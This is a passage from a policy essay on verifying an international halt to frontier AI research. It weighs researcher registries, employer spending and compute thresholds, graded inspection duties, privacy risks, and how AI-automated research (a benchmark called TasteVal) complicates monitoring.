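National agencies would keep the list, and foreign inspectors could check part of it against publications, patents and theses. Inspectors would have less evidence for company researchers who never published. A government with a secret project would leave the project's staff off the list.

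Scher and colleagues' precedent for employment monitoring is the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The centre helped scientists find work, which gave them a reason to stay in touch with it. A treaty that put thousands of AI researchers out of their jobs could also help them find work, and some would then register willingly.

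### Coverage by employer

A treaty could take names from an employer's payroll without judging each person's past. Scher defines "high-risk organizations" as those relatively likely to carry out important restricted research because of their expertise, resources or similar lawful work. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify even if they stopped frontier research and only ran existing models. Scher expects an agreement to require such organisations to declare themselves.

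Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a test that is easier to measure. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They propose the test for regulating companies, so using it to decide which AI workers a treaty covers is an inference.

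They argue that lawmakers would have to update this trigger less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models. It avoids disputes over which computation counts, such as whether to include failed training runs. A rule about companies can also address risks that have little to do with any one model, such as poor protection of algorithmic secrets or careless vetting of new staff.

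A $1 billion spending threshold is much too high for a treaty like MIRI's. A run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a group could pay for hundreds of prohibited runs a year without reaching the threshold. The sample wording would also fail under a halt. Companies would spend less once they gave up frontier research, and by the second full calendar year none of them would meet the test. A treaty would have to count past spending instead, for example by covering any organisation that had passed a lower figure in any year since 2020.

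With a backward-looking test, the list of employers would hardly change. The number of people covered would then depend on hiring and on whether the treaty kept covering those who left. Without a halt, growing budgets would push more companies over a fixed dollar figure, but better training methods would not. A spending test, like a fixed compute threshold, would therefore miss small groups whose models are improving. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread far behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

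*The California Report* warns that company-based thresholds could also cover too many companies, including huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. Counting only AI research spending, as the sample law does, should keep most of them out. A rule covering individual workers would need a similar limit within each company to exclude employees such as sales staff.

Auditors could check spending against accounts and tax records, and names against the payroll. A company might split its research among several subsidiaries so that none reached the limit, but courts already have ways to deal with this. American labour law, for instance, can treat firms that operate as one business as a single employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers, five to ten in the United States by their estimate.

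Splitting the work across borders would be harder to deal with, because no national court would have jurisdiction over all of it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for preventing the part of the work done on its territory.

### A compute filter and a second test

Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds only as an "initial filter". Models above the threshold undergo capability tests and risk assessments, which determine which safety measures the developer has to take. The general principle is that a crude measure should trigger light duties that are easy to reverse, while a more accurate measure can justify heavier ones. They compare this approach to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which proceed to a fuller assessment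 only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

The EU's AI Act has a similar structure. Article 51, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the act's category of models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, on the same site, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. If the arguments are too weak, the model stays in the category. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the arguments must be based on the model's capabilities.

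The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a review after six months if it has new reasons. The act therefore allows exceptions to the compute threshold in both directions.

Neither Heim and Koessler nor the act applies this to individuals, but a treaty could. It would presume that everyone in a listed role at an organisation above the compute threshold was covered. Individuals could then be exempted by showing that they had learned nothing in their job about making models more capable or cheaper to train. The authority could also add someone at an organisation below the threshold, such as an academic with an unusually efficient training method. The second test would be based on a person's work, so inspectors wouldn't need to measure what any model can do.

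Suppose the filter selects 5,000 people, and 3,000 of them are removed after showing that they prepared data, maintained machines or tested products. If officials then add 500 researchers from smaller groups, the final list has 2,500 names, half as many as the original, and is much closer to the people the treaty is concerned with. The list would grow as groups gained compute or officials found more people to add. Better training methods would not add anyone automatically, so groups that became capable that way would be covered only if officials noticed them.

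The burden of proof is harder for people to meet than for companies. An AI developer has lawyers and all the records of its model, while a former employee may have no lawyer and no records, and the evidence may be in confidential files at a company that no longer exists. A treaty could require employers to supply job records, and could release from coverage anyone whose challenge the authority had not answered within, say, 90 days.

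Inspectors could check most claims against code repositories, internal documents and interviews with colleagues. But researchers would have a reason to keep their expertise out of these records. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that companies have an incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities in their models if finding one would bring them under regulation.

### Light duties for many, interviews for few

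A treaty can set its first threshold low and still be tolerable if that crude test triggers only light duties. Scher's catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms includes several that would place little burden on most workers. For example, organisations could keep records for inspectors to request, and have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. The most demanding mechanisms include resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, and secured offices where people may not bring their own phones.

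Under a graded system, everyone in the wider pool might submit a short annual declaration of their employer and field. Only people who develop training methods and a random sample of the rest would have interviews. The table compares this with interviewing everyone once a year. It uses the earlier illustration, in which the pool has 5,000 people at signing and a fixed capability threshold covers 40,000 three years later if g is 10×.

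| Rule | People on the list after three years | Interviews that year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold, everyone interviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Fixed capability threshold, everyone interviewed | 40,000 | 40,000 | 400 |
| Same capability threshold, graded duties | 40,000 | 2,760 | 53 |

All the figures in this calculation are invented for illustration. It assumes that an interview takes two days of an inspector's time, checking a declaration takes an hour, and inspectors work 200 eight-hour days a year. In the graded system, inspectors interview 2,000 people because of their roles and 2% of the other 38,000. Under these assumptions, the graded system covers eight times as many people as the fixed compute threshold with almost the same number of inspectors.

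It also reduces the harm from mistakes about g. If the authority sets the threshold too low, most of the people it wrongly includes lose about an hour a year. The authority can therefore be cautious about capability without putting tens of thousands of people through interviews.

The random interviews work better against large groups than small ones. If each person has a probability q of being chosen in a year, the chance that inspectors interview at least one member of a group of n people is

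P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each person has a 2% chance of being interviewed, the chance of interviewing at least one member is 64% for a group of 50 and 18% for a group of 10. The chance of exposing a violation is lower because, as Baker and colleagues note, the value of interviews depends on whether the people involved can lie without being caught. A group that never declared itself wouldn't be in the sample, so inspectors would still need whistleblowers, intelligence and chip monitoring to find it.

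### Privacy and misuse

All of these lists would record where a country's AI researchers work, and the more detailed ones would record what they know. A government could use this information to pressure critics or stop people from emigrating, and a foreign intelligence service could use it for recruitment. Scher warns of political repression, leaks and the suppression of legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes much safer because they are minimally invasive.

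Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any action when a verification tool can also be used for enforcement. They also think better lie-detection technology could be abused. Scher lists research into it as an option, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening.

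The MIRI draft's safeguards seem to conflict. Article IX calls for reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, without filtering. Read literally, Article X would send a French or Indian researcher's employment record to both governments. National agencies could hold the names and show inspectors only a sample, but a government hiding a project could then remove the names of the project's staff before anyone drew the sample.

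Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and more transparency. If they are right about superintelligence, this is a strong argument for an agreement, but it doesn't help negotiators choose between a list of 2,000 people and one of 40,000.

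Graded duties intrude less on most people, but they put far more people on file, and a later government could use the register of declarations as a surveillance list without having to search for anyone. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring that a person's record be deleted a few years after they leave the field. That would be easier to do for people in adjacent work than for former frontier researchers, whose know-how is the reason for monitoring them.

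### When AI systems do the research

All four alternatives assume that progress depends on people with rare skills, but Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides evidence that AI systems can already do part of this work better than experts.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. The eight machine-learning problems included choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The model being tested described each experiment, and a separate AI coding agent ran it on a single H100. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent and had the same limit of 40 hours of chip time. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

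Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same score. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The test covers only part of a researcher's job. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so it doesn't show whether a model can pick one worth solving. Progress was also easy to measure. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an older model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the submissions they classified, whether from models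 or experts. The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

Even so, the results weaken the case for choosing people by their expertise. If an AI system can supply the missing skill, the pool N(C, t) grows towards everyone who can get the chips and a capable enough model. In one version of the test, Opus 4.8 designed the experiments and wrote all the code. It was about 0.8 times as efficient as the best experts and cost around $101 an attempt. Someone directing a system like that might have no history in AI research and work for a company that isn't on any list.

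Automation also leaves fewer people who could reveal a violation. At a 2% interview rate, the chance of interviewing at least one member of a declared group falls from 64% to 10% if AI systems reduce the group from 50 people to five. Whistleblowing also becomes less likely because, as Baker and colleagues point out, it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

If a secret project will need chips but hardly any experts, as Scher argues, an agreement should focus increasingly on finding chips and checking what they do. That would probably work for large training runs, but small experiments remain a problem. Forty hours on one H100 comes to about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP at its rated speed, roughly a seventieth of the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold. A secret group would also need chips to run the AI researcher itself, but relatively few. So even if chips are the main thing the group needs,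 it might need too few for inspectors to find. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest verification problem.

The draft lets known chips keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research substantially, but the TasteVal results make that judgment harder to rely on. Scher's options include screening models' conversations for prohibited research and allowing chips to run only approved models. He also suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a new model's training data, but that would not affect capable models that already exist.

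Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious work. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, so an agreement would rely on them most in its first years, just as automation was making them less effective.

Even if AI systems did nearly all the research, it would still be worth covering people who run data centres, who can copy the parameters of a research-capable model, or who approve what it works on. Many of them have never published a paper or designed a training method, so a list based on research careers would miss them.
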